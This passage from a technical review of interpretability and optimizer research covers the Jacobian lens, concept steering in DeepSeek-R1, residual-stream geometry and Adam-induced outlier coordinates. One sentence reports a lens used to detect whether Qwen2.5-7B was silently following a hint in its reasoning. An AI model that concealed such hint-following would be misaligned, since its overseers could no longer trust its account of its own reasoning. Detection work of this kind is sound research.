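They also split ordinary concept vectors, computed as differences of means, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. In one test, the model had to name something it had been told to think of, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the five most likely outputs. In the other, the model had to answer two-step questions like the one about the spider, and a swap succeeded if the new answer became the most likely output.

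| Result | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the concept vector's variance in the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the concept's J-space components held fixed | 0% | 6% |

So most of a concept vector had little effect of its own on these tasks. A share of 6–7% corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.25 between the concept vector and the component that produced most of the effect.

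Other tasks didn't depend on these directions. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Claude also uses character counts to break lines, and these counts lie on a curve in earlier layers. Changing number words in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed the model's answer when it was asked for the count, but not where it broke the line. Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, over the widest range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected tasks such as classifying sentiment.

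Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, a neuroscientific theory in which a small shared store makes information available to many processes in the brain. They limit the comparison to function and take no position on subjective experience. Swapping the vectors v(y) changes which word the model names, but this is expected because the researchers chose those vectors for their average effect on words. The more informative findings are that the same vectors carry intermediate results that never appear in the output, and that routine tasks don't need them.

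### Criticisms and the GPT-2 test

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it has no exact vector for a concept that no single token names. It also averages over very different contexts, which adds noise. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that ask for a related fact succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Number swaps succeeded least often. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or whether the token vectors miss its number directions. In some layers, the later weights amplified certain autoencoder directions even more than they amplified the token vectors, which also suggests that the lens only approximates the directions that matter.

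A simpler explanation of the two-step results is that "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, so swapping the country would also swap the answer. The difference in depth is evidence against this for Claude. A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the main findings, but on some prompts swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate step. The lens's advantage as a detector is also uncertain. In a test of whether Qwen2.5-7B was silently following a hint, the lens scored 0.746 and a baseline using only word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance.

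The Jacobian lens did clearly worse than the logit lens in an independent test on GPT-2. Across 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the other. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which should have been its strength. Refitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the median rank it gave the next token in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so a few unusual positions can badly distort the average, but the logit lens still did better everywhere.

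This counts against the lens as a general improvement on the logit lens, at least in small models. It has less bearing on the claim about a special function, because the test didn't include swaps and a direction that carries an intermediate result wouldn't necessarily predict the next token. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the largest version tested has 355 million parameters, compared with 27 billion for the Qwen model.

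### Steering with mathematical concepts

Many steering studies use concepts without exact definitions, such as emotions, so it is hard to say what a good concept vector should contain. Gangloff used 201 mathematical concepts: 101 structures such as groups and rings, 35 proof techniques, 24 constructions, 18 particular objects, 14 properties and operations, and 9 theorems. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Each concept vector is the average activation at the last token of its texts minus the average over all concepts. This centring matters because the average cosine between concept vectors was between 0.68 and 0.84 when a single baseline set of texts was used instead.

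The main experiments used two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Gangloff measured steering intensity as the length of the added vector relative to that of a typical activation, and varied it from 0.005 to 2. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, an intensity of 0.15 turns the activation by about 9 degrees, and 0.55 by about 29 degrees.

To test the vectors, Gangloff steered texts about one structure towards or away from a more general one, such as from a group towards a monoid. He then ran the resulting text back through the model without steering and measured how far the activations extended along the concept vector. This measurement tracked the steering only within a narrow range of steering strengths. For the larger model, the range was 0.15 to 0.55. For the smaller one, it was 0.24 to 0.55 when subtracting the vector and 0.36 to 0.55 when adding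 it. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent.

Inside the window, the text changed much less than the reading. Gangloff calibrated a second language model as a judge by inserting sentences about a concept into ordinary answers. On prompts unrelated to the concept, adding one sentence that didn't name it raised the reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge detected the change. Steering raised the reading more, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected almost no difference. Steering made the concept's name more common only in texts where the concept was already relevant.

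Adding and subtracting a concept did not have equal and opposite effects. In the smaller model, adding the general concept at intensity 0.36 raised the frequency of its name from 0.51 to 0.69 per 100 words, while subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.43. The judge detected the subtraction, though not much more than it detected random directions, and did not detect the addition. At intensity 1.3, subtracting the concept should have lowered its reading but raised it by 28 to 209 standard deviations, while adding it changed the reading by between −12 and +3. The output at that intensity consisted of repeated connecting words or stray punctuation, so these readings are weak evidence about the concept.

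### Reading and writing vectors

To explain the weak steering, Gangloff compared each concept vector, which is used to detect the concept, with a writing vector. The writing vector is the direction from the Jacobian lens that most raises the score of the concept's name. He then steered with the concept vector and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how much its probability rose. The table gives the rank of the name's first token over two steering intensities. Steering with the writing vector gave the name a median rank of 1 in every group.

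| Concepts | Mean cosine of reading and writing vectors, 7B and 32B | Median rank of the name, 7B | Median rank of the name, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.06 and 0.09 | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematics, everyday names such as "ring" | 0.03 and 0.02 | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Mathematics, other names | 0.02 and 0.01 | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Across all the mathematical concepts, the median cosines were 0.02 and 0.01, about the size expected for two random directions. A concept vector with a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02 needs 50 to 100 times the intensity of the writing vector to raise the name's score as much, and the text becomes incoherent at much lower intensities. The names of mathematical concepts with higher cosines also ranked higher during steering. The emotions' cosines are also small, but several times larger than those for mathematics. This may help explain why Sofroniew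 and colleagues found large effects of emotion vectors at an intensity of 0.05, though in a different model.

Of the 48 emotions, 43 have one-token names, but only 15 of the 136 mathematical concepts in this comparison do. This complicates the comparison because the first token of a longer name is a poor substitute for the whole name. Restricting the comparison to one-token names reduced the gap between emotions and mathematics but didn't remove it. In sets of 12 names, where guessing would succeed 8% of the time, an emotion's concept vector was closest to the right writing vector in 78% of cases in the larger model, against 28% for mathematics.

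Writing vectors also work poorly for reading. In the smaller model's own reasoning, a writing vector only weakly predicted that a concept's name would appear 64 tokens later, with an AUROC of 0.59 within a text. These results agree with the split of concept vectors in Claude, where the larger part had little effect. The two studies aren't fully independent evidence, because both rely on the Jacobian lens.

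### What concept vectors keep of a known structure

Mathematics also makes it possible to check the vectors against known relations. In Gangloff's inclusion graph, an arrow leads from one structure to another if every instance of the first is an instance of the second. There is a path from "field" to "ring", for example, because every field is a ring, but none leads back. The test covered 97 structures and 520 pairs of a structure and one of its ancestors, meaning a more general structure that one can reach by following arrows. It asked how strongly texts about concept c score on the vector of concept c′, relative to that concept's own texts:

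r(c → c′) = v(c) · v(c′) / (average score of the texts of c′ on v(c′))

This ratio fell steadily with distance in the graph, so nearby concepts had similar vectors. But when ancestor pairs were compared with unrelated structures at the same distance, they had the higher ratio in 49% to 55% of comparisons across four models, which is no better than chance. The results are too uncertain to rule out a modest effect, and at distance 3 in one model the average ratio was 0.42 for ancestors and 0.37 for unrelated structures.

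Gangloff also tested whether r(field → ring) is larger than r(ring → field), and likewise for the other pairs. This held in 54% to 59% of pairs, which was again compatible with chance. The dot product is the same in both orders and the denominator is close to the squared length of v(c′), so if the dot product is positive, the test mostly checks whether the more general concept has the shorter vector. It would under the hierarchical orthogonality of Park and colleagues, because if the step from ring to field is perpendicular to the ring vector, the field vector is longer by Pythagoras' theorem.

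That orthogonality also failed in a direct test. Using the estimator of Park and colleagues, Gangloff found a cosine of about −0.68 between a parent's vector and the step to its child, where the theory requires 0. For unrelated concepts, the cosine was −0.70. This doesn't refute the earlier results on nouns, because Gangloff's vectors came from activations for whole texts, while the earlier ones came from the unembeddings of single words.

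Most of what the vectors did capture was also available from the words. Gangloff represented each text by the weighted frequencies of its words and word pairs, compressed to 512 numbers, and built concept vectors from these. These vectors reproduced the fall with distance. Once he removed the part of the model's ratios that the word-based vectors predicted, the rest no longer fell with distance. Word statistics were also better at separating texts about a concept from other texts, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.72 to 0.79 for the activations. Much of that gap arose because he read the activations only at the last token. Averaging them over all tokens gave 0.95 to 0.97.

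The models encoded more information than these vectors showed. Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on structures it hadn't seen. The difficult cases were near misses, such as a group that isn't abelian (one where the order of combining two elements can matter). The probe distinguished near misses from true statements with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one, while a probe on word counts failed completely.

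The ordinary concept vectors could not make this distinction. The "abelian group" vector measures whether a text discusses the concept, regardless of whether the concept applies. Texts about S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, scored higher on it than texts about the integers, although the integers under addition are abelian and S₃ is not. S₃ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it often discuss the order in which elements are combined.

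A different method recovered much of the missing information. For questions such as "Is x an abelian group?", Gangloff read the activation at the last token of the object's name, before the name of the structure appeared, and subtracted the average for objects that don't belong to the structure from the average for those that do. On objects left out of the calculation, the resulting vectors separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 on questions and 0.73 to 0.89 on texts, compared with 0.44 to 0.67 for the ordinary vectors. The new vectors are also differences of means, so the ordinary ones failed because of the choice of texts, token and baseline. The new method got at most two of the six hardest contrasts right on texts, and Gangloff tested it only on whether objects belong to structures, not on whether one structure includes another.

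### Geometry around the predicted token

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) organized activations around the model's own prediction rather than a chosen concept. For each prompt, Guda removed the component along the unembedding vector of the token the model was about to predict, then divided the remaining directions into bands by how much the activations varied along them across prompts. The first band has the most variation and the second has the next most. The other directions form a large remainder, and the most variable of these make up a third band.

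He estimated the dimension of each band with the participation ratio, which indicates roughly how many directions share the variation. Across ten instruction-tuned models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192, the first band had about 4 dimensions and the second about 10.5 for short questions with fixed answers. The remainder had between 33 and 65. None of these figures grew with model width. With open-ended prompts, the first band averaged 13.6 dimensions, so the estimates depend on the prompts as well as the models.

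To test what the bands do, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one band, about 70% of the way through the network, at every step of generation. The rotation changes the direction of the component in that band but keeps its length. Tokens in the table are numbered from 0.

| Band scrambled | Average position of the first changed token | Outputs that changed at once | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
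|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.17 | 64.0% | 42.3% |
| Second | 5.63 | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Third | 6.52 | 23.1% | 6.5% |

Given an opening line about a spacecraft, for example, Llama 8B normally continued the story. With the first band scrambled, its output began with a request for more context. With the second band scrambled, the output matched the normal continuation for 31 tokens and then gave different details. Scrambling twelve random directions had much less effect, and the output first changed at about token 23.

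The rotation had to continue throughout generation because the models can correct a single disturbance. When Guda rotated the first band once in an early layer, its component turned by more than 100 degrees, but in the seven models without expert routing it returned to within 2 degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. A one-time intervention that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction.

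Every band is perpendicular to the prediction direction by construction, so when Guda interprets the bands as ordered by closeness to the prediction, "close" only means early in the ranking by variation. He also emphasizes that the prediction direction is about 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. Such angles are unremarkable in 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction is typically about 87 degrees from the nearest direction in a twelve-dimensional subspace.

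The scrambling results may also have a simpler explanation. The first band contains the most variation, so rotating it probably moves the activation further than rotating the others. The decisive control would repeat the analysis with another token's unembedding vector in place of the predicted token's. Guda lists this kind of control among the tests still to do, along with scrambling at other depths, and acknowledges that his random directions are not a completely clean comparison.

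He found that, in the remainder, prompts from the same group were less alike than prompts from different groups in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set. This strange result may be partly due to arithmetic. If the first two bands absorb most of the differences between group averages, what is left within each group nearly sums to zero, apart from an average that all prompts share. The centring identity from the previous section then pushes the cosines within each group below those between groups.

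### Special by function or special by coordinates

Guda and the team of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues both call their directions "privileged". These directions are special, if at all, because of how they relate to the model's weights and outputs. The term here doesn't refer to a privileged basis of fixed coordinate axes.

Rotating the model shows the difference. Suppose we multiply every activation and unembedding vector by a rotation R and adjust the other weights to match. The average Jacobian J becomes RJRᵀ, and the vector for token y becomes

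(RJRᵀ)ᵀ R u(y) = R Jᵀ u(y) = R v(y)

Each word direction rotates along with the activations, so its effect on the output stays the same. The rotation would generally spread a pattern in coordinate 17 over many coordinates. A model can therefore have directions with a special function even if all its axes are ordinary, and an unusual axis need not have any special function.

The two claims also need different controls. To test for a privileged basis, one compares the coordinate axes with random directions. To test whether directions are special because of their function, a better control is to rotate the proposed directions together while leaving the model unchanged. This preserves all the angles between them but breaks their relation to the weights. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used this control when they looked for attention heads that copy word directions from one token's position to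 another. The heads that best copied the real directions did so more strongly and more faithfully than the heads that best copied the rotated ones.

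## Training experiments on the optimizer and preferred axes

Trained transformers have extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, even though its axes should have no special role. One can rotate the stream and adjust the weights without changing any output. Tim Dettmers had observed these extreme values in large models, where some coordinates reached up to 20 times the value of any other, and Elhage and colleagues tried to explain them in their 2023 paper on privileged bases. Their model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A large feature pointing in a random direction would typically have only about 1/√1,280, or 3%, of its length along each coordinate.

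Much of the later evidence comes from research on quantization, which stores a model's numbers at low precision to save memory. Outliers make this difficult. Four bits can distinguish only 16 levels. If one coordinate is 50 and the rest are around 1, levels covering −50 to 50 are almost 7 apart, so most of the other coordinates round to zero.

Nearly all the training experiments test only for outlier coordinates. Finding them doesn't imply that concept directions, such as the one for gender, lie along the axes.

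### The kurtosis test

Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]²

Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution. (Excess kurtosis subtracts 3, so a normal distribution has a value of 0.) Elhage and colleagues computed kurtosis over the coordinates of one activation at a time and averaged the results over many tokens.

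They predicted a kurtosis of 3 for the activations of a model without preferred axes. A random direction can be generated by drawing every coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescaling the vector to length one, because such draws favour no direction. If every feature has a random direction, each one adds roughly normal values to the coordinates. Sums and multiples of independent normal values are also normal, so the coordinates of the whole activation should be roughly normal, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

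A single coordinate can have a large effect on kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates have standard normal values and one more has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation would spread the 20 over all the coordinates, at about 0.56 each.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes differ from random directions. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a difference, because features aligned with the axes would also give 3 if their strengths followed a normal distribution. Papers compute kurtosis in different ways, so figures are comparable within a paper but not directly between papers. For example, He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first take the root mean square of each coordinate over many tokens and then compare the coordinates, which gives 1 when all of them are equally large.

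### Excluding normalization and rounding

LayerNorm was a plausible cause of the preferred axes, because both its mean subtraction and its gains depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has no subtraction and uses a single gain for all coordinates, so it works the same way however the residual stream is rotated. The model performed equally well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

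The other suspect was numerical precision. Computers round numbers, and adding a very large number to a very small one loses digits, so it might help a model to keep features of different sizes in separate coordinates. Rotating the finished model hardly changed its test loss, which counted against this explanation but left open that rounding matters during training. They therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

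- In the shared-rotation model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the residual stream and reversed it when writing back.
- In the independent-rotations model, every reading and writing step had its own rotation.

Both models learned about as well as the original, so transformers don't need preferred axes to train well. In both, the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But the shared-rotation model had outliers as strong as the original's when measured after the rotation, in the coordinates that the layers' weights use. The independent-rotations model had only slight outliers there, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore depend on the weights' coordinates, and they become large only when many layers share those coordinates.

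This left the Adam optimizer, which treats coordinates separately, as the main candidate. But Elhage and colleagues had reached it by elimination and said that an unidentified mechanism was still possible.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights w a small distance against the gradient g of the loss, so that w becomes w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. An optimizer is rotationally equivariant if rotating the starting weights, and the loss function with them, only rotates the whole training path. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give the short proof for SGD. After a rotation R, the weights are Rw and the gradient is Rg. The next step leads to

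Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

which is the rotated version of where the original run would have gone. The same holds for every later step.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient, and subtracts η·m/√v from the weight, where η is the learning rate. A weight whose gradients are usually small therefore takes larger steps relative to its gradient. At the first step, m/√v is +1 or −1, the sign of the gradient. With a gradient of (1, 0.1), Adam's first step is along (1, 1). If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78) and the step is again along (1, 1), but rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), which is 45 degrees from the original step. The steps differ because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring the coordinates before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after it.

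Equivariance also leads to a prediction about finished models. Suppose that three conditions hold:

1. The architecture works the same way in every rotated version of the residual stream.
2. The initial weights come from a distribution that favours no direction, such as independent normal values.
3. The optimizer is rotationally equivariant.

Every training run then has rotated counterparts that were equally likely at the start, and they remain rotated copies of one another throughout training. The model may still develop a very large component, but it is equally likely to point in any direction, so the expected kurtosis is about 3. If one of the conditions fails, preferred axes become possible but not inevitable. Separate gains for each coordinate break the first condition during training, even though one can merge them into the next matrix afterwards.

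### Changing only the optimizer

The most direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD plus momentum. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the next one, and SGD is still equivariant when it is used. The comparison used such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

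In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a larger set of comparisons on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They also built a variant of Adam called OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step from the result, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still adjusts the steps coordinate by coordinate, but its coordinates don't match the model's. In the table, "modified" attention adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that a head can give little attention to every token. Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better.

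| Optimizer | Gains in normalization | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the average m) | One for all coordinates | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One for all coordinates | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
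| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. OrthoAdam is a better control than SGD because it learns about as fast as Adam and reaches nearly the same perplexity, so slow learning can't explain the missing outliers. The result also held for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. With OrthoAdam and modified attention, kurtosis for tokens after the first fell from 352 to 3.0, and perplexity stayed about the same.

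The last three rows show that changing the optimizer isn't enough to remove the outliers. Separate gains bring them back, as the symmetry argument allows. The effect of ordinary attention is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores, which don't depend on the orientation of the stream. Ordinary softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, and heads with no relevant token to attend to tend to attend to the first one. In a longer-trained model of the same size, OrthoAdam with ordinary attention lowered the kurtosis of later tokens from 142 to 20, but that of the first token only from 515 to 446. The symmetry argument doesn't explain this result, but the two are consistent, since OrthoAdam isn't equivariant either and merely depends on different axes.

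### Why the outliers are so large

Changing the architecture while keeping Adam also affects the outliers. He et al. found outliers with every normalization method they tried, and kurtosis was highest with a method that had no trainable gains. They then removed normalization and replaced its benefits, mainly by scaling down each layer's update and controlling the size of attention scores. At 1.2 billion parameters, the resulting model, still trained with a version of Adam, had the same perplexity as the standard model, 13.9. Its kurtosis peaked at around 20 and was up to four orders of magnitude lower than the standard model's.

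A possible reason is that the outliers usefully rescale the other coordinates, as *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues. With RMSNorm, one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. If 1,279 coordinates have a size of about 1 and the last grows to 50, the root mean square rises from 1 to 1.72, and normalization reduces the others to about 58% of their previous size. In the paper's experiments, activations stayed small throughout training when models had another way to rescale, a gate inside the normalization step. When models instead had a learned multiplier for each coordinate, outliers surged during the first 10% of training and then faded as some of the multipliers grew.

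This account is compatible with the explanation based on Adam. The need to rescale can explain why a component grows large, and Adam can explain why it lies on an axis. Rescaling alone can't explain the axis, because a large component in any direction would shrink the rest of the activation equally well. Together, the two accounts would also explain why removing a normalization step can nearly eliminate the outliers, even though that step has no preferred axes.

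### Which optimizers are equivariant

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives an exact criterion for optimizers whose step depends only on the current gradient. It concerns models that use two weight matrices U and V only through their product UVᵀ, as attention does with its query and key weights. Rotating both matrices by Q leaves the product unchanged and turns the gradient G of either one into GQ. An update rule respects this symmetry exactly when it has the form

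update = H(GGᵀ) · G

where H is any rule that produces a matrix from GGᵀ. Such a rule is equivariant because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ. The rotation therefore doesn't change H, and the update becomes H · GQ, the old update rotated by Q. Singh proves that no other rule of this kind works. In gradient descent, H is a constant. A nonlinear function applied to each entry of G separately, such as the sign in Adam's first step, fails the test.

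To test whether this affects what a model learns, Singh used each of nine optimizers to reconstruct a hidden 40 × 40 matrix from far fewer measurements than it has entries. The hidden matrix had rank 3, meaning that its rows can be described with three directions. Infinitely many other matrices also fitted the measurements perfectly, so the optimizer determined which one the training found. The error below is the size of the difference between the reconstructed and hidden matrices, divided by the size of the hidden matrix.

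| Group | Optimizers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | Gradient descent, Adam with one shared step size, Muon, Shampoo | 0.313 or less in every run |
| Coordinate-wise | Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion, Adafactor | 0.337 or more in every run |

These results are for each optimizer's best learning rate, and the separation has exceptions. Muon did poorly at the learning rate that fitted the measurements fastest. Signum, a coordinate-wise method, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decreased over a long enough period. Shampoo with a fixed setting did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes.

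Singh also tested how much of Adam's disadvantage comes from the broken symmetry. Adam's average error was 0.570, and sharing one step size among all coordinates reduced it to 0.201. Sharing step sizes only within each row, which restores the symmetry but still lets step sizes differ between rows, gave an error of 0.461. Restoring the symmetry therefore closed only about 30% of the gap. Most of the rest came from giving different parts of the matrix different step sizes.

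In the experiment most relevant to language models, Singh trained two copies of a small transformer on addition modulo 47, using the same data in the same order. Before training, he rotated the query and key weights of each attention head together in one copy, which left the function it computed unchanged. To measure the effect of rounding errors, he also trained copies that differed only by tiny random changes to the weights.

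After one step with Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the slightly altered copies. By the end of training, the products of the twins' query and key weights differed by 56% relative to their size. This product determines the attention scores and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates inside the head. With SGD or a shared step size, the rotated twins stayed as close as the altered copies. With Muon, the twins diverged later in training, but so did the altered copies, which suggests numerical error. An initial choice of axes that doesn't affect the outputs can therefore change what Adam learns, including properties that pass the tests of Yao and colleagues for genuine properties of a function. The result concerns only axes inside attention heads and isn't evidence about outliers in the residual stream.

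### Models trained with Muon

Muon has made it practical to train large language models with a mostly equivariant optimizer. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a version called MuonClip. If the averaged gradient of a weight matrix is UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the gradient's separate directions, Muon takes a step along UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. Rotating either side of the gradient matrix only rotates the step. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that developers usually combine Muon with Adam for embeddings and biases.

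In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. (This is a different Park from the one who introduced the causal inner product.) Some versions had an extra learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the unembeddings. These matrices separate the embeddings' axes from those of the residual stream.

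| Main optimizer | Optimizer for embeddings | Single gain in normalization | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

The usual combination of Muon and Adam was hardly better than Adam alone. This fits the symmetry argument, since every version except the last has an obvious remaining source of preferred axes, either separate gains or embeddings that Adam trains in the stream's coordinates. The table doesn't include the cleanest test, Muon throughout with a single gain and no extra matrices. If the argument is right, that version should also have an excess kurtosis close to 0.

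Park, Lee and colleagues then trained the full design on a trillion tokens, and it still developed no outliers. But its attention heads continued to concentrate on the first tokens of the text, so this pattern doesn't require outliers. The result also shows that ordinary softmax doesn't necessarily produce outliers, although it did with OrthoAdam. The evidence comes from only one model size.

Results for Shampoo show that equivariance doesn't reliably predict outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with several optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, although both are equivariant by Singh's criterion. Higher learning rates raised the ratio with every optimizer. The models used RMSNorm, which normally has a separate gain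 for each coordinate, so an equivariant optimizer didn't guarantee the absence of outliers. This doesn't explain why Shampoo's outliers were larger than Adam's. The outliers also mattered less for quantization than researchers had assumed, as Shampoo's models lost the least accuracy at 4 bits in all sizes above 125 million parameters.

Switching to Muon after pretraining has little effect on outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight benchmarks. The Muon models had lower activation kurtosis on four, slightly higher on two, and practically the same on the other two. Fine-tuning starts from weights that may already favour certain axes, which would break the second condition of the symmetry argument. An equivariant optimizer does not tend to remove this preference.

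### Whether preferred axes are useful

Models with preferred axes don't learn better than those without, judging by the runs with built-in rotations. But Adam may work better in a model's original coordinates than in rotated ones. Maes and colleagues trained networks with Adam in rotated coordinates, using a procedure like OrthoAdam's but varying the scope of the rotations. When the rotation mixed all of a model's weights, training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small vision transformer. Adam's averages of squared gradients became more alike, which left it less able to adapt step sizes to individual weights.

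Narrower rotations hurt training less. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no significant harm and slightly helped GPT-2. In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, those weights correspond to the stream's coordinates, so Adam seems to gain little there from treating the coordinates separately. GPT-2 learned faster when Adam replaced the standard axes with the main directions of each layer's gradient, updated every 200 steps.

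Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, deliberately introduced a preferred direction. They broke the rotational symmetry between an attention head's queries and keys, and a similar symmetry between its values and outputs, by adding untrained vectors, redrawn for each training batch, to the queries and values. They designed this change mainly for an optimizer that behaves like a frictionless moving body. With such an optimizer, the symmetry acts like conservation of angular momentum, and motion that only rotates the weights uses energy without reducing the loss.

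In GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, the change substantially improved optimizers that need little memory, and the frictionless optimizer became competitive with SOAP, which needs more. If b is the average vector added to the queries, it multiplies the unnormalized attention weight of a token with key k by e^(k·b), so a head can give more weight to a class of tokens by learning keys that point along b. Some heads did this for classes with a recognizable meaning. This shows that a model can make meaningful use of a direction that researchers have singled out, though that direction didn't have to be a coordinate axis.

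### Whether concepts lie on the axes

High kurtosis can occur even when no concept lies along an axis. In the example with 1,279 normal coordinates and one outlier, the kurtosis was 74 although everything except the outlier had a random orientation. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were outliers for every input. They suspect these outliers are a by-product of the optimizer and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. A coordinate with exactly the same value in every text would belong to the shared component that inflates raw cosines and cancels in differences of means.

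Individual coordinates can also acquire a function. In one model the size of GPT-2 small, coordinate 275 came to represent uncertainty. When an activation pointed entirely in the coordinate's negative direction, the model predicted each word roughly in proportion to its overall frequency, and neurons that responded to ambiguous text pushed the coordinate further in that direction. The effect began with the embedding of "the", which happened to start with an unusually low value at that coordinate. This chance value doesn't fully explain why the function aligned with an axis. The whole embedding of "the" had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the axis, so training probably singled out the coordinate. The alignment was still imperfect, because coordinates 360 and 573 shared the function.

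To test the second claim, one would compute directions for many known concepts and examine their coordinates. A random direction in 1,280 dimensions typically has a largest coordinate of about 0.1, while a direction along an axis has one coordinate of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Repeating this for models trained with Adam, OrthoAdam and Muon would show whether the optimizer aligns concept directions with the axes. The optimizer comparisons described here measure the coordinates of activations or weights instead, so they don't answer this question.

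## Studies of how directions form in training and turn between layers

The optimizer experiments compared finished models, so they couldn't show when a concept direction appears or whether it changes afterwards. Other researchers track directions across checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), layers, and texts that put the same concept in different contexts. These studies mostly observe models without changing how they train, so they are better at showing what happens than why.

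### How often two terms must occur together

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why a model represents some factual relations linearly and not others. They studied 25 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the final activation that predicts the object, similar to the maps from child to parent concepts.

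The main score, causality, measures how often an edit based on this map makes the model give a different object from the same relation. For instance, editing the activation for "Miles Davis" should change the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar".

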